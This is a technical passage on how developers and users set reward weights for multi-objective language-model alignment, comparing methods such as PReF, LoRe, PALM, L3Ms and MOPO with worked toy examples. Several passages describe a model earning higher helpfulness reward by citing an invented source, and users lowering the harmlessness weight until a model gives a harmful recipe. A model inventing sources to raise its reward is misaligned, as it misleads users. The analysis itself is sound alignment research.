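Developers usually find weights by trial and error. *L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2024) notes that they are often checking whether the output meets a requirement rather than weighing a trade-off. For example, a developer who wants summaries of under 100 words may raise the weight on brevity until the summaries are short enough. The final weight depends on the model and the reward scales, and doesn't measure how much quality the developer would give up for a shorter summary.

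Weights can also be implicit in the training data. Dhillon and colleagues cite a project that trained a single reward model on three times as much helpfulness data as harmlessness data. That ratio influences the balance between the two much as explicit weights would.

Other developers rely on intuition. Badrinath and colleagues use weights of 0.95 on safety and 0.05 on readability, and the only reason they state is the "relative importance" of the two. Intuition is more reliable for ranking objectives than for setting the ratio between their weights. Weights of 0.90 and 0.10 would also put safety far ahead, but would double the weight on readability. Making a text easier to read could then offset a rise of about 11 percentage points in the probability of unsafe content, instead of about 5.

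Compute limits how many weightings researchers can try. *MENTOR* (2025), a method for teaching models to use tools, describes adjusting the weights only when one reward dominated the others or training became unstable, because each new weighting would have needed a full training run. The final weights were 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, which don't sum to one. They were meant to keep three training signals in balance, not to express anyone's priorities.

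Putting more weight on an objective doesn't guarantee a better score on it either. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training language models to write process models, which are formal descriptions of how work gets done, with three rewards for different kinds of quality. Raising the syntax reward's share of the total weight from a third to 60% lowered the syntax score from 0.926 to 0.662. The paper suggests that the new weighting made the reward signal less informative and so destabilised training.

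Reward weights are hard to tune even when the goal is clear. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du et al., 2026) asked 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. Participants watched 15 pairs of video clips and saw which clip in each pair an expert preferred. After each change to the weights, they could check whether the expert's choice scored higher.

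Five participants worked with this information alone. They made 50 adjustments on average, but agents trained on their final weights landed on the pad 20% of the time. The standard error was 20 points, which suggests that one person's weights worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never. The remaining six participants also saw an overall score for agreement with the expert. They made 44 adjustments on average, and their agents landed on the pad 63% of the time. The study is small and doesn't involve a language model, but its participants had the advantage of being able to test new weights without training anything.

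### What users find hard to state

A user may have a clear priority and still be unable to turn it into numbers. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness. If this person asks for weights of (0.75, 0.25), the model may not behave as they intended.

This can happen with the original three replies, A = (8, 2), B = (5, 6) and C = (1, 9). At a helpfulness weight of 0.75, A totals 6.5, B 5.25 and C 3, so the user gets the full answer, including the recipe. A user who wanted B, the mostly helpful answer without the recipe, needed a weight between 3/7 and 4/7.

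Calling one objective "three times as important" as another doesn't specify how much of one is worth how much of the other. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as how much one objective must gain to compensate for a loss on another, and lists 12 important mistakes people make in setting one. Simple importance ratings also leave out these amounts. *Prioritising data items for business analytics* (2020) warns that such ratings regularly give distorted results, partly because people disagree about what a 5 out of 10 means. People also tend to spread weights too evenly, which *Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (2015) lists among the biases that are difficult to correct.

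Studies of software with sliders show that people can know their priorities without being able to predict how a setting will affect the result. *VeriPlan* (2025) tested a planning tool that lets people set how strictly a language model must obey each rule. One participant set two patient-safety rules to 100% and a less important rule to 70%. Four participants felt that the sliders conveyed their priorities well, but three of those four also found the effect of the settings unclear. One participant said, "I don't exactly know what percentage leads to different outcomes."

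In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026), 11 of 12 participants preferred sliders for qualities that vary by degree, such as warmth and formality. One of them had to try the maximum on some sliders before understanding what the middle values meant.

### How much does a wrong weight cost?

Let R(π) be the list of average rewards that a policy π earns, and let J_w(π) = w·R(π) − β·KL be their weighted sum minus the KL penalty. Suppose the true weights are w but the developer uses ŵ. If π* is the best policy for w and π̂ is the best policy for ŵ, the loss from using the wrong weights is J_w(π*) − J_w(π̂).

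Switching from ŵ to w changes any policy's score by (w − ŵ)·R(π), because the KL penalty doesn't depend on the weights. The loss is therefore:

loss = (w − ŵ)·(R(π*) − R(π̂)) − [ J_ŵ(π̂) − J_ŵ(π*) ]

The bracket can't be negative, because π̂ is the best policy for ŵ. Dropping it gives an upper bound:

loss ≤ (w − ŵ)·(R(π*) − R(π̂))

Suppose the true helpfulness weight is 0.5 but the developer uses 0.6, with no KL penalty. At the true weights, B is best with a total of 5.5, and A totals 5. At the mistaken weights, A totals 5.6 and B 5.4, so the model gives A, and the loss is 0.5. The true weights minus the mistaken ones are (−0.1, 0.1), and B's rewards minus A's are (−3, 4), so the bound is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. The bound exceeds the loss by 0.2, which is A's lead over B at the mistaken weights.

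An error in the weights therefore causes a loss only if it changes the outcome. A helpfulness weight of 0.55 is also wrong, but it causes none because it still selects B. If imperfect training leaves π̂ short of the best score for ŵ, the shortfall is added to the bound.

A KL penalty smooths out the jump. With a uniform reference model and β = 1, both policies give some probability to each of the three replies. Using a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5 then gives a loss of 0.12, compared with a bound of 0.26. Using 0.55 gives a loss of 0.03, so halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter.

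Computing the bound requires the rewards of π*, which nobody can measure without knowing w. Kim and colleagues use the same reasoning to derive a bound that doesn't need them. If no single weight is off by more than δ, the loss is at most 2·δ·R_max, where R_max is the largest sum of the absolute values of average rewards that any policy can reach. In the example, R_max is 11 and the bound is 2.2, more than four times the actual loss.

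These losses are measured in reward points, which can make a serious change look small. In this example, a loss of half a point out of 5.5, or 9%, is the difference between a safe explanation and a recipe.

The choice of weights mattered much more in some experiments than in others. *SCRIBE* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with one reward for its intermediate steps and another for the final result. The model scored 63.3 on the AIME25 mathematics test when the steps had 0.3 of the weight, but 33.4 when they had 0.7. *LatentWeave* (2026), which optimises a model's internal states while it answers questions about images, reports that scores differed by less than two points across four weightings, even though the weight on correctness ranged from 0.15 to 0.70. *ProSR* (2026) varied two reward weights from 0.05 to 0.20, and average accuracy stayed between 68.5% and 69.3%.

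All three measured accuracy, which everyone wants more of, so their results show how robust training is to the choice of weights, but not how much a user loses when the weights don't match what that user values.

### The right weights can change with the prompt

In *Preference Orchestrator*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that the best weights depend on the question, and that users struggle to find them for each one. Their example is a request for advice about a sensitive political topic, where it is unclear how to balance honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness.

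Suppose a user asks one question about a dangerous chemical and another about a prescribed medicine, and each has three possible replies with the same scores as A, B and C. The right helpfulness weight is 0.3 for the chemical question, which makes C best, and 0.7 for the medicine question, which makes A best. The table shows the loss from using one weight for both questions.

| Fixed helpfulness weight | Reply to both questions | Loss on the chemical | Loss on the medicine | Average loss |
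|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3/7 | C | 0 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Between 3/7 and 4/7 | B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Above 4/7 | A | 2.8 | 0 | 1.4 |

Even the best fixed weight gives the wrong reply to both questions.

Liu and colleagues prove, under smoothness assumptions, that the average loss from fixed weights is at least a constant times the average squared distance between those weights and the right weights for each prompt. They conclude that adapting the weights to the prompt is better. But the theorem also gives only a lower bound on the loss from adapted weights, so that loss could still be high.

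Their experiment is more persuasive. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B with four rewards, including truthfulness and helpfulness, using either equal weights for every prompt or weights predicted for each one. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the win rate against a fixed GPT-4 model was 44.2% with equal weights and 63.5% with predicted weights. However, equal weights were a weak baseline, since a model trained only to imitate good answers reached 48.5%. They also didn't search for better fixed weights.

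Some of the apparent need to change weights from prompt to prompt may come from poor reward models. If every reasonable reply to a question about baking bread is harmless, a good harmlessness model gives them all nearly the same score, so the weight on harmlessness hardly affects which reply ranks highest. Prompt-specific weights are necessary only when the prompt changes how much of one reward is worth giving up for another, as it might when a nurse asks a question rather than a curious stranger.

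### A satisfied user doesn't reveal the weights

A user can be happy with a reply even if the weights used to choose it were wrong. Every helpfulness weight between 3/7 and 4/7 selects B, so a user who likes B could have a true weight of 0.45 or 0.55.

Suppose the two possible replies to another prompt score D = (7, 3) and E = (3, 7). With a weight of 0.45 on the first score, E wins by 5.2 to 4.8, and with a weight of 0.55, D wins by the same margin. A developer who knows only that the user approved of B can't tell which reply this user would want.

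With more objectives, the single interval becomes a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. *A Preference Elicitation Approach for the Ordered Weighted Averaging Criterion* (2022) describes the polyhedron of weight vectors compatible with each observed choice under a related rule. More choices can shrink the region only if different weights inside it would rank the alternatives differently, so asking again about A, B and C would not narrow it.

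### No weights can restore a missing objective

Suppose the model can also give a reply F that scores (5.5, 6), slightly higher than B on helpfulness and the same on harmlessness. F seems more helpful because it cites a convincing source that the model invented. If neither reward model checks sources, F scores higher than B at every positive helpfulness weight and ties with it at zero. The user can't fix this by moving the slider, because it only adjusts the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, not accuracy.

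Leaving out an objective is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the error bound still applies in principle, but nobody can calculate the bound without scores for the missing objective. Rame and colleagues' guarantee for rewarded soups has the same limit, because it covers only users whose true reward is a weighted sum of the rewards used in training.

People overlook objectives. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite research showing that firms often consider too few criteria when they evaluate strategic options. In the study of sliders for text, some participants did not know which qualities to control. Five of the 12 edited the prompt directly because a quality they wanted had no slider.

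The damage is smaller when the missing objective is correlated with the ones that remain. Kim and colleagues built a small set of models using four of 19 reward dimensions, chosen for having little overlap. When they tested the set on weightings of all 19, the results got only moderately worse. Merged image-captioning models from Rame and colleagues did better than the separate experts on some metrics that neither had trained on. Both results concern qualities that someone had already thought to measure. Accuracy, if nobody measures it, may even conflict with the measured objectives, because an invented source can make a reply look more helpful.

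### A compromise may suit nobody

Disagreement between users creates another problem, even if each knows their own weights. Suppose one user's helpfulness weight is 0.8 and another's is 0.2. The first prefers A, with a total of 6.8, and the second prefers C, with 7.4. A developer who averages their weights gets 0.5 and serves B to both. B totals 5.2 for the first user and 5.8 for the second, so each loses 1.6 points.

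Averaging the weights also maximises the average of the users' totals, so B is the best single reply by that standard. But the average lies closer to the majority's weight. If seven users in ten have a weight of 0.8 and three have 0.2, the average is 0.62 and everyone gets A. The majority loses nothing, and each member of the minority loses 4.2 points.

Rame and colleagues object to aligning models with a consensus user because doing so can represent marginalised groups unfairly. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Souping*, also argue that a single reward built from everyone's feedback fails users with conflicting needs. They add that a system generally doesn't know a new user's weights before interacting with that user.

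A range of weights can represent uncertainty about one person's preferences or disagreement among several people. *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences* (2021) uses a range of weight vectors to represent the opinions of several decision-makers. More information can narrow the range for one person, but it won't resolve a real disagreement between people who want different things.

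### Can users try settings and choose afterwards?

Rame and colleagues favour choosing the weights after seeing the results, rather than in advance, because users can then make better-informed trade-offs. A user who tries helpfulness weights of 0.75 and 0.5 will see that the second leaves out the recipe, and can pick the second without knowing what the number means. This deals with unfamiliar reward scales and with sliders whose effect is hard to predict, and it lets users with different values make different choices.

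With two objectives, if helpfulness rises steadily with its weight, the user can start in the middle and halve the range after each reply, searching 11 settings in at most four trials. With more objectives, there is no single order in which to search. Steps of 0.1 give 286 settings for four objectives, so reading ten replies at each setting means reading 2,860.

Lee and colleagues point out that if every setting has its own model, each one needs its own training run. The user's search would then require 286 runs. Merging, decoding methods and preference-conditioned models avoid most of that training, but the user still has to read the outputs.

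Choosing which weights to try more carefully helps. For four objectives, Kim and colleagues started from a grid of 14,911 weight vectors, trained models at only 11 or 12 of them and kept five. Evenly spaced trials can waste effort on weights that produce nearly the same reply. When the researchers asked a model whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the replies at (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) were nearly identical, apart from a few garbled tokens, but the reply at about (0.70, 0.30) was clearly different. A user who tried only the middle and the ends might have concluded that changing the weights had very little effect.

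Trying different settings leaves several of the earlier problems unsolved. A user who settles on B after testing one prompt may still get the wrong choice between D and E on the next. If the right weights change with the prompt, the user would have to repeat the search for each kind of question. An invented source does harm only if the user doesn't notice it, and a user who doesn't notice it may choose the setting that produced it.

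### Who may set the safety weight?

The error bound uses the user's own weights as the standard. That is reasonable for humour or brevity, where a bad choice mostly affects the person who made it, but harmlessness also protects other people. A user who wants the recipe can get it by raising the helpfulness weight above 4/7, and by that user's weights, that is the correct response. Letting people try settings makes this easier, because they can keep lowering the harmlessness weight until the model complies.

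There is still a case for giving users some control. Badrinath and colleagues distinguish the designer's objectives from users' preferences and acknowledge that users may often rank helpfulness above safety. One of their examples is a request for the worst swear words, which a model could answer fully with little harm. A toxicologist may have good reason to want a detailed answer about a poison. If a developer fixes one high safety weight for everyone, the model will refuse some of these requests unnecessarily.

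A compromise is to let users vary the harmlessness weight above a minimum. In the example, a minimum of 0.5 would rule out A. But a minimum weight doesn't guarantee a minimum level of harmlessness. Suppose the replies to another prompt score (10, 1), (4, 6) and (1, 9). With both weights at 0.5, they total 5.5, 5 and 5, so the most harmful reply gets the highest total even though the harmlessness weight meets the minimum.

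Rame and colleagues support "personalization within bounds" and suggest that experts trained on carefully inspected rewards could set those bounds. Users could mix the experts in any proportion but not go beyond the range they span. However, the bounds would be only as strict as the most permissive expert. If one expert were trained on helpfulness alone, a user could put all the weight on it, so every expert would need some safety training.

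Someone must also decide how much safety counts when all the other criteria favour the other side. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examines comparisons on four criteria from HUMAINE, a dataset of human evaluations. In 756 cases, three criteria favoured one side and the fourth favoured the other. In 238 of these, the fourth was "trust, ethics and safety". The paper tests a declared range of acceptable weights that settles the other 518 cases but leaves these 238 undecided, although both groups have the same margin on a single combined score. It presents this range as an explicit choice, not as something inferred from the people affected.

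Whoever sets the limit also needs a way to enforce it. A company that runs the model on its own servers can check the weights before using them. If the weights are part of the prompt, a user might write other weights in the question, and the model could follow those instead. If the company releases the experts' parameters, anyone who downloads them can choose any mixture, including one with negative coefficients.

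## What can replace known weights?

A developer who doesn't know the right weights can instead use a user's choices between replies, the text of the prompt, a rule that protects whoever gets the worst result, a small set of models to choose from, or minimum scores. These options differ greatly in how much effort they require from the user, and they rely on different assumptions.

### Inferring weights from comparisons

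People who can't put a number on their priorities can usually say which of two replies they prefer. If a user's hidden reward is a weighted sum, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(w·(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))

Reward models supply the scores, so only w is unknown. The developer fits the w that makes the user's choices most probable, which is a small logistic regression with one weight per objective.

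Suppose a user compares the original three replies, A = (8, 2), B = (5, 6) and C = (1, 9). If the helpfulness weight is w, B scores 4 − 7w more than A and 7w − 3 more than C. If the user prefers B to both, w must be between 3/7 and 4/7. The user doesn't need to know the reward scales, because rescaling a reward moves this range without changing the user's choices.

This reasoning holds only if the user never chooses against their own weights, but the formula allows for mistakes. A user with a weight of 0.5 prefers B to A only 62% of the time, and a user with a weight of 0.7 gives both of the earlier answers 25% of the time. If all weights were equally likely at the start, the two answers raise the probability that w lies between 3/7 and 4/7 only from 14% to 26%. The developer needs more comparisons, and some are far more useful than others.

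Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, worked out how much one comparison reveals in a simple case. Half the users always pick the more helpful response, and half always pick the more honest one. After one choice, the best possible guess about which type a user belongs to is wrong with probability:

1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

Here ρ is the correlation between helpfulness and honesty scores. A choice shows which score determined it only when the two scores favour different responses. Otherwise, the guess is right half the time. The error rate is zero at ρ = −1, 25% at ρ = 0, 37% at ρ = 0.7 and 50% at ρ = 1.

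Kobalczyk and colleagues also trained a network to predict a user's choices from past ones. On artificial data with two types of user, its accuracy rose from 75% with no past choices to 88% with three and 97% with ten. On real responses rated for helpfulness and honesty, with ten past choices it nearly matched reward models trained for one type of user. But the researchers had kept only pairs in which one response was rated more helpful and the other more honest, and accuracy fell when they included other pairs.

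Showing people several examples at once can also help. Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (*Promptable Behaviors*, 2023) trained simulated household robots to follow weights on objectives such as speed and safety. People compared two groups of robot runs, each produced with a single weight vector, and each answer narrowed the range of possible weights. In their human evaluation, group comparisons were 17.8% more effective than comparisons of single runs. A developer could also ask people to compare groups of language model replies, since a single reply may not be typical of the weights that produced it.

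### Learning the objectives as well as the weights

The methods above need a score for everything users care about. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, learn the scores from people's choices too. Their method, PReF, works as follows:

1. Collect comparisons from many people and record who made each one.
2. Train a network to give every response several scores, and fit a set of coefficients for each person, so that the weighted scores explain everyone's choices.
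3. Show a new user a prompt with two responses and record the choice. Pick the pair for which the predicted preference could vary most among the coefficients that are still plausible.
4. Refit the user's coefficients after each answer, leaving the network unchanged.
5. After 10 to 20 answers, steer a language model with the coefficients, using an inference-time method such as those in earlier sections.

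Step 3 avoids wasted questions. After a user prefers B to both A and C, a useful next question would be to compare D = (7, 3) with E = (3, 7) from the previous section, because the answer splits the remaining range in half. Step 2 is less stable because the scores and coefficients are both unknown and are multiplied together. Shenfeld and colleagues start with a standard matrix factorisation of the table of choices, then refine it with a penalty on large coefficients.

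With simulated users, PReF predicted each user's choices better than an ordinary reward model after five answers from that user. Real users preferred GPT-4o responses adapted to them over its default responses 67% of the time. Some of that advantage could come from changes that would have pleased anyone. Giving each user a response made with another user's coefficients would show how much came from personalization.

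Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use nearly the same factorisation, but their weights are non-negative and sum to one. In the simplest version, they replace the last layer of an existing reward model with one that outputs several scores, and train only that layer and the users' weights. For a new user, they fit just the weights, from what they describe as a handful of comparisons. The learned scores can then serve as the objectives for rewarded soups or multi-objective decoding. PReF's coefficients can be any size, so they can be larger for a person who chooses consistently than for one who often wavers, whereas LoRe has no separate number for consistency.

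Learning the scores partly solves the problem of missing objectives. If enough people reject replies with invented sources, the network can learn a score that reflects accuracy, even though nobody named accuracy as an objective. It can't if people don't notice that the sources are invented.

The learned scores are unlabelled, however, and the factorisation isn't unique. Suppose a user has coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2 on two scores, s₁ and s₂. Coefficients of 0.5 on s₁ + s₂ and 0.3 on s₁ − s₂ give the same reward for every response. A user therefore can't read the coefficients and correct them, and a developer who wants a minimum weight on harmlessness may find no coefficient that corresponds to it.

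Testing these methods is also hard. Researchers can check predictions against choices people have already made, but those people aren't available to judge newly generated responses. Bose and colleagues warn that language models used as substitute judges tend to favour majority preferences, which is a serious flaw in a test of personalisation.

### Choosing a reply or a mixture directly

UserAlign, the method in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025), looks for a good reply to the current prompt instead of building a lasting record of the user's weights. It generates a pool of replies and asks the user to compare pairs until one reply is good enough. It assumes the user's answers contain no mistakes, so each answer rules out part of the range of possible preferences, as in the example with B, and a single mistaken answer can rule out the user's true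 preferences. A tolerance, ε, controls when the questions stop. On one task, the method scored 71% after an average of 1.5 questions at ε = 1, 85% after 5.0 at ε = 0.5, and 96% after 21.1 at ε = 0. On another, reaching 95% took 49.3 questions, which is a lot of reading for one reply.

Spectral Souping, from Chow and colleagues, fits mixing coefficients instead of reward weights. The developer first trains many experts, each for a different preference. As in DPO, the log ratio between an expert and the reference model gives an implicit reward R_k. The method then fits coefficients λ to the user's comparisons by minimising:

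−log σ( Σ_k λ_k·(R_k(preferred) − R_k(rejected)) )

The decoder uses the same λ to combine the experts' scores for each token, so the user's weights don't have to be converted into mixing coefficients. This avoids a problem with rewarded soups, where the best mixing coefficients can differ from the user's weights.

Chow and colleagues tested it on three tasks with five simulated users each. With a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, its performance relative to a model trained separately for each user was 83% on general requests, 88% on writing prompts for an image generator and 72% on sleep coaching. It needed 15 to 32 experts, and performance dropped sharply with fewer than 7 for general requests, 5 for image prompts and 13 for sleep coaching. The tests also used far more feedback than PReF's 10 to 20 answers, such as 512 samples per user for sleep coaching. Their theoretical bound on the loss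 doesn't reach zero even when the experts can represent the user's ideal policy exactly.

PReF, LoRe and Spectral Souping all assume that one set of weights suits a user on every prompt. If the right weights change with the topic, fitting one set of weights to all of a user's choices gives a compromise that may suit no topic. Kim and colleagues add that comparisons for each user are expensive to collect, and that preferences can change after the user has answered.

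### Can a prompt reveal its author's priorities?

Preference Orchestrator, the method of Liu and colleagues, needs nothing from the user except the prompt. A small network reads the prompt and outputs the weights. To train it, the researchers take a dataset of human comparisons, score each preferred response on every objective, and convert the scores into target weights:

w_k = exp(r_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(r_j/τ)

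A preferred response's scores don't show how much the annotator valued each objective. The method assumes they do, on the reasoning that annotators preferred these responses for striking a good balance. Suppose an annotator prefers B to both A and C, which implies a helpfulness weight between 3/7 and 4/7. With τ = 1, the formula turns B's scores of (5, 6) into target weights of 0.27 and 0.73. Those weights give the highest total to C, a refusal that the annotator had rejected.

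The formula also depends on where each score's zero point is set, which comparisons can't determine. Adding 2 to the helpfulness score of every reply changes no one's preferences, but it changes B's scores to (7, 6) and the target weights to 0.73 and 0.27, which makes A win. MEAL, described earlier, uses the same formula, and in its tests the resulting weights, used alone, did worse than random ones.

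Preference Orchestrator nevertheless gets good results. Liu and colleagues used the predicted weights instead of random ones in the second stage of a method similar to RiC. On assistant dialogue with three equally weighted objectives, harmlessness rose from 0.03 to 0.47 and humour from 0.65 to 1.03, while helpfulness fell from 1.31 to 1.28. The network may be learning which objectives matter for which topics, which can be useful even if the exact weights are wrong. These tests measured reward scores, and the tests on general requests used GPT-4o as judge, so neither shows that the weights match the priorities of the person who wrote the prompt.

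A prompt can reveal some of those priorities. For example, someone who writes "in one sentence" wants brevity. Hwang and colleagues had ChatGPT convert a written instruction into weights after showing it six examples from human experts. This is faster than using comparisons, but comparisons gave better results in their experiments.

When a prompt doesn't indicate the user's priorities, a network that predicts weights from the prompt has to give everyone who writes it the same weights. If those people disagree, the weights can only be a compromise that may suit none of them. This method can therefore handle priorities that vary by topic, but not people who disagree about the same topic.

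### Planning for the worst case

A developer with no information about individuals can look for a policy that does acceptably well whatever the weights turn out to be:

maximise over π: min over w of [ w·R(π) ] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

R(π) is the list of the policy's average rewards. The weighted sum is lowest when all the weight is on the objective with the lowest reward, so this amounts to maximising the lowest reward. Robust multi-objective decoding (RMOD), a 2025 method, aims to do this during text generation. If the model must choose one of the three replies, it picks B, whose lowest score is 5, compared with 2 for A and 1 for C.

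The rule needs no weights, but it compares raw scores, so its choice depends on their scales. If every helpfulness score were ten times as large, the lowest scores would be 2 for A, 6 for B and 9 for C, and the rule would choose the refusal. Adding 6 to every helpfulness score has the same effect, with lowest scores of 2, 6 and 7. With a weighted sum, rescaling the scores can also change the choice, but adding a constant to all of them cannot.

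MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, protects people instead of objectives. It sorts the people who gave feedback into groups with similar preferences, fits a reward model to each group and maximises the reward of the worst-off group:

maximise over π: min over groups g of E[r_g(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The table applies this to the earlier example in which seven users in ten have a helpfulness weight of 0.8 and three have 0.2.

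| Reply | Majority's total | Minority's total | Average over all users | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.8 | 3.2 | 5.72 | 3.2 |
| B | 5.2 | 5.8 | 5.38 | 5.2 |
| C | 2.6 | 7.4 | 4.04 | 2.6 |

Maximising the average selects A, and protecting the worst-off group selects B. Switching from A to B gives each member of the minority 2.6 more points and each member of the majority 1.6 fewer, and lowers the average by 0.34. Protecting the worst-off group doesn't take group size into account, so everyone would still get B if only one user in a thousand had a weight of 0.2. It also assumes that a point of reward means the same in every group, which comparisons made within each group can't establish.

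MAESTRO (Lee et al.) uses a similar formula for a different purpose. Its adversary chooses hard weights for training, and the user still has to supply the weights afterwards.

### Offering a small menu of models

Worst-case methods have to serve everyone with one policy. PALM, from Kim and colleagues, builds a small set of models, called a portfolio, that contains a nearly optimal model for every possible weight vector. The user then chooses from the menu without stating any weights. PALM has three stages:

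1. **Build a grid of weights.** The method sets one objective to 1 and gives each of the others zero or a value that grows by a constant factor, then rescales the list to sum to one. With two objectives and the values 0, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, this gives helpfulness weights of 1, 0.89, 0.80, 0.67 and 0.5, and their mirror images. Weights close to zero get special care because a fixed spacing can double them: 0.05 becomes 0.1 when the nearest grid point is 0.1.
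2. **Train models only where necessary.** Before training at a new weight vector, the method calculates an upper bound on the best score there. If an existing model already comes close to the bound, no training is needed.
3. **Remove models that others can replace.**

Suppose the grid contains helpfulness weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, there is no KL penalty, and the developer accepts a shortfall of 10%. Training at the two ends gives C, with a total of 9, and A, with a total of 8. The best achievable total is a convex function of the weights, so at 0.5 it can't exceed the average of 9 and 8, which is 8.5. A and C each total only 5 at that weight, so PALM trains a third model and gets B, with 5.5. Averaging neighbouring totals again gives a bound of 7.25 at 0.25, where C already has 7, and 6.75 at 0.75, where A has 6.5. Both are within 10%, so PALM stops after three training runs instead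 of five.

The pruning stage then removes B. At a weight of 0.5, A and C are only 9% below B, so together they cover the whole grid. A user who wanted the safe explanation now has to choose between the full recipe and a refusal. With a tolerance of 5%, PALM would have kept all three. A model can have a nearly optimal reward and still behave quite differently from the best one, so the developer should look at the removed models before discarding them.

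The formal guarantee is that for every w, some model π in the portfolio satisfies:

J_w(π) ≥ (1 − ε)·(best possible J_w) − δ

J_w is the weighted reward minus the KL penalty. In practice, the "best possible" score means the best that the available training procedure can achieve. If μ is the relative tolerance, α the smallest non-zero value in the grid and d the number of objectives, then ε is at most 2μ and the number of models is at most:

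d·(2 + (6/μ)·log(1/α))^(d−1)

The allowance δ also shrinks as μ and α get smaller. The bound on the number of models grows exponentially with the number of objectives. For μ = 0.3 and α = 0.01, it is 188 for two objectives, about 27,000 for three and 3.3 million for four. If each user cares about only a small, fixed number of objectives, the bound instead grows polynomially with the total number of objectives.

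Real portfolios were much smaller, as the largest portfolio from each of Kim and colleagues' experiments shows:

| Task | Objectives | Weight vectors in the grid | Weight vectors optimised | Models kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Assistant dialogue | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

PALM's portfolios generally had smaller worst-case shortfalls than portfolios of the same final size built from evenly spaced or random weights. PALM optimised more models before choosing which to keep, but it also usually did better than a version that used an evenly spaced grid with a similar number of runs.

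With a menu, users don't have to predict how weights of 0.75 and 0.25 will affect the replies, because they can read the replies and pick the option they prefer. This approach still assumes that the developer has scored the right objectives and that the user's preference is a weighted sum of those scores. The user's choice also depends on the prompts they happen to read.

### Replacing weights with minimum levels

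Constrained methods let developers state a requirement directly instead of searching for weights that meet it:

maximise R₁(π) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to R_i(π) ≥ b_i for every other objective i

Setting requirements still produces weights, but the algorithm finds them. Each requirement that limits the result gets a multiplier, which acts as a weight. A requirement that the model more than meets gets a multiplier of zero, whereas a fixed positive weight would keep pushing the model to improve on an objective that was already good enough.

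L3Ms, from Dhillon and colleagues, minimise the error in imitating good answers while keeping each average reward above its minimum. They do this with a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that rises steeply near the minimum. For k requirements, the barrier gives objective i an effective weight of:

μ / (k·max(R_i − b_i, μ²))

With two requirements and μ = 0.1, the weight is 0.05 when the average reward is one point above the minimum, 0.5 when it is 0.1 points above, and 5 when it is at or below the minimum. Training gradually lowers μ, which makes the barrier sharper.

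Requirements on rewards can express preferences that a weighted sum can't, such as a length of 50 to 75 tokens. If one reward is the number of tokens and the other is minus that number, their weighted sum favours either the longest possible response or the shortest, or ignores length when the weights are equal. Dhillon and colleagues set that range as a requirement for LLaMA-7B. Its responses averaged 64 tokens, compared with 122 without the requirement, and the imitation error hardly changed. The team also trained models to meet seven different pairs of minimum scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. These models met the minimums with consistently lower imitation error than models trained by a rival method that learns the multipliers.

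Those minimums apply to averages, so a policy can meet a safety minimum and still give some harmful responses. Suppose a developer requires an average harmlessness of 5 and otherwise wants the most helpful policy. Always giving B satisfies the requirement with a score of 6. Giving A a quarter of the time and B the rest also satisfies it, with a score of exactly 5, and raises helpfulness from 5 to 5.75. Ignoring the KL penalty, the optimal policy under this constraint therefore gives out the recipe in a quarter of its replies. Dhillon and colleagues describe two stricter alternatives. One is a minimum for every response, which they consider difficult to achieve in practice, and the other is a limit on the share of responses that fall short.

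*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues against weights because it is unclear what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" implies. Its method, MOPO, works directly on comparisons and sets its minimums as probabilities. A harmlessness minimum of 0.6 means the model's responses should be preferred for harmlessness over those of a fixed comparison policy at least 60% of the time. Such a minimum is easier to interpret than a raw reward score and doesn't depend on the scale of any reward model. Because estimates of this probability from limited data can be too optimistic, MOPO applies the minimum to a deliberately pessimistic estimate.

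But Agnihotri and colleagues acknowledge that developers don't know the exact minimums. MOPO therefore resets them at regular intervals to a fraction of the level the model reached earlier in training. With a fraction of 0.9, each reset allows a drop of 10%, so after five resets the minimum could be as low as 59% of the original level. The resets can keep an objective from collapsing suddenly, but they don't hold it to a fixed safety standard.

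MOPO's advantage in the tests was small. With Zephyr-7B and three objectives, it scored higher than PARM on helpfulness (0.39 vs. 0.31) and humour (0.22 vs. 0.17) but lower on harmlessness (0.17 vs. 0.23). With the smaller phi-1.5 model, its leads over PARM on helpfulness and harmlessness were within one standard deviation.

Minimum levels are clearest for qualities with a natural unit, such as length in words or the share of unsafe replies. A minimum of 4 on a learned helpfulness score is no easier to choose than a weight, because someone has to look at responses near that score to learn what it means. The minimums may also be impossible to meet together. For example, no mixture of A, B and C averages at least 7 on both objectives, so a developer who set those minimums would have to decide which one to lower.
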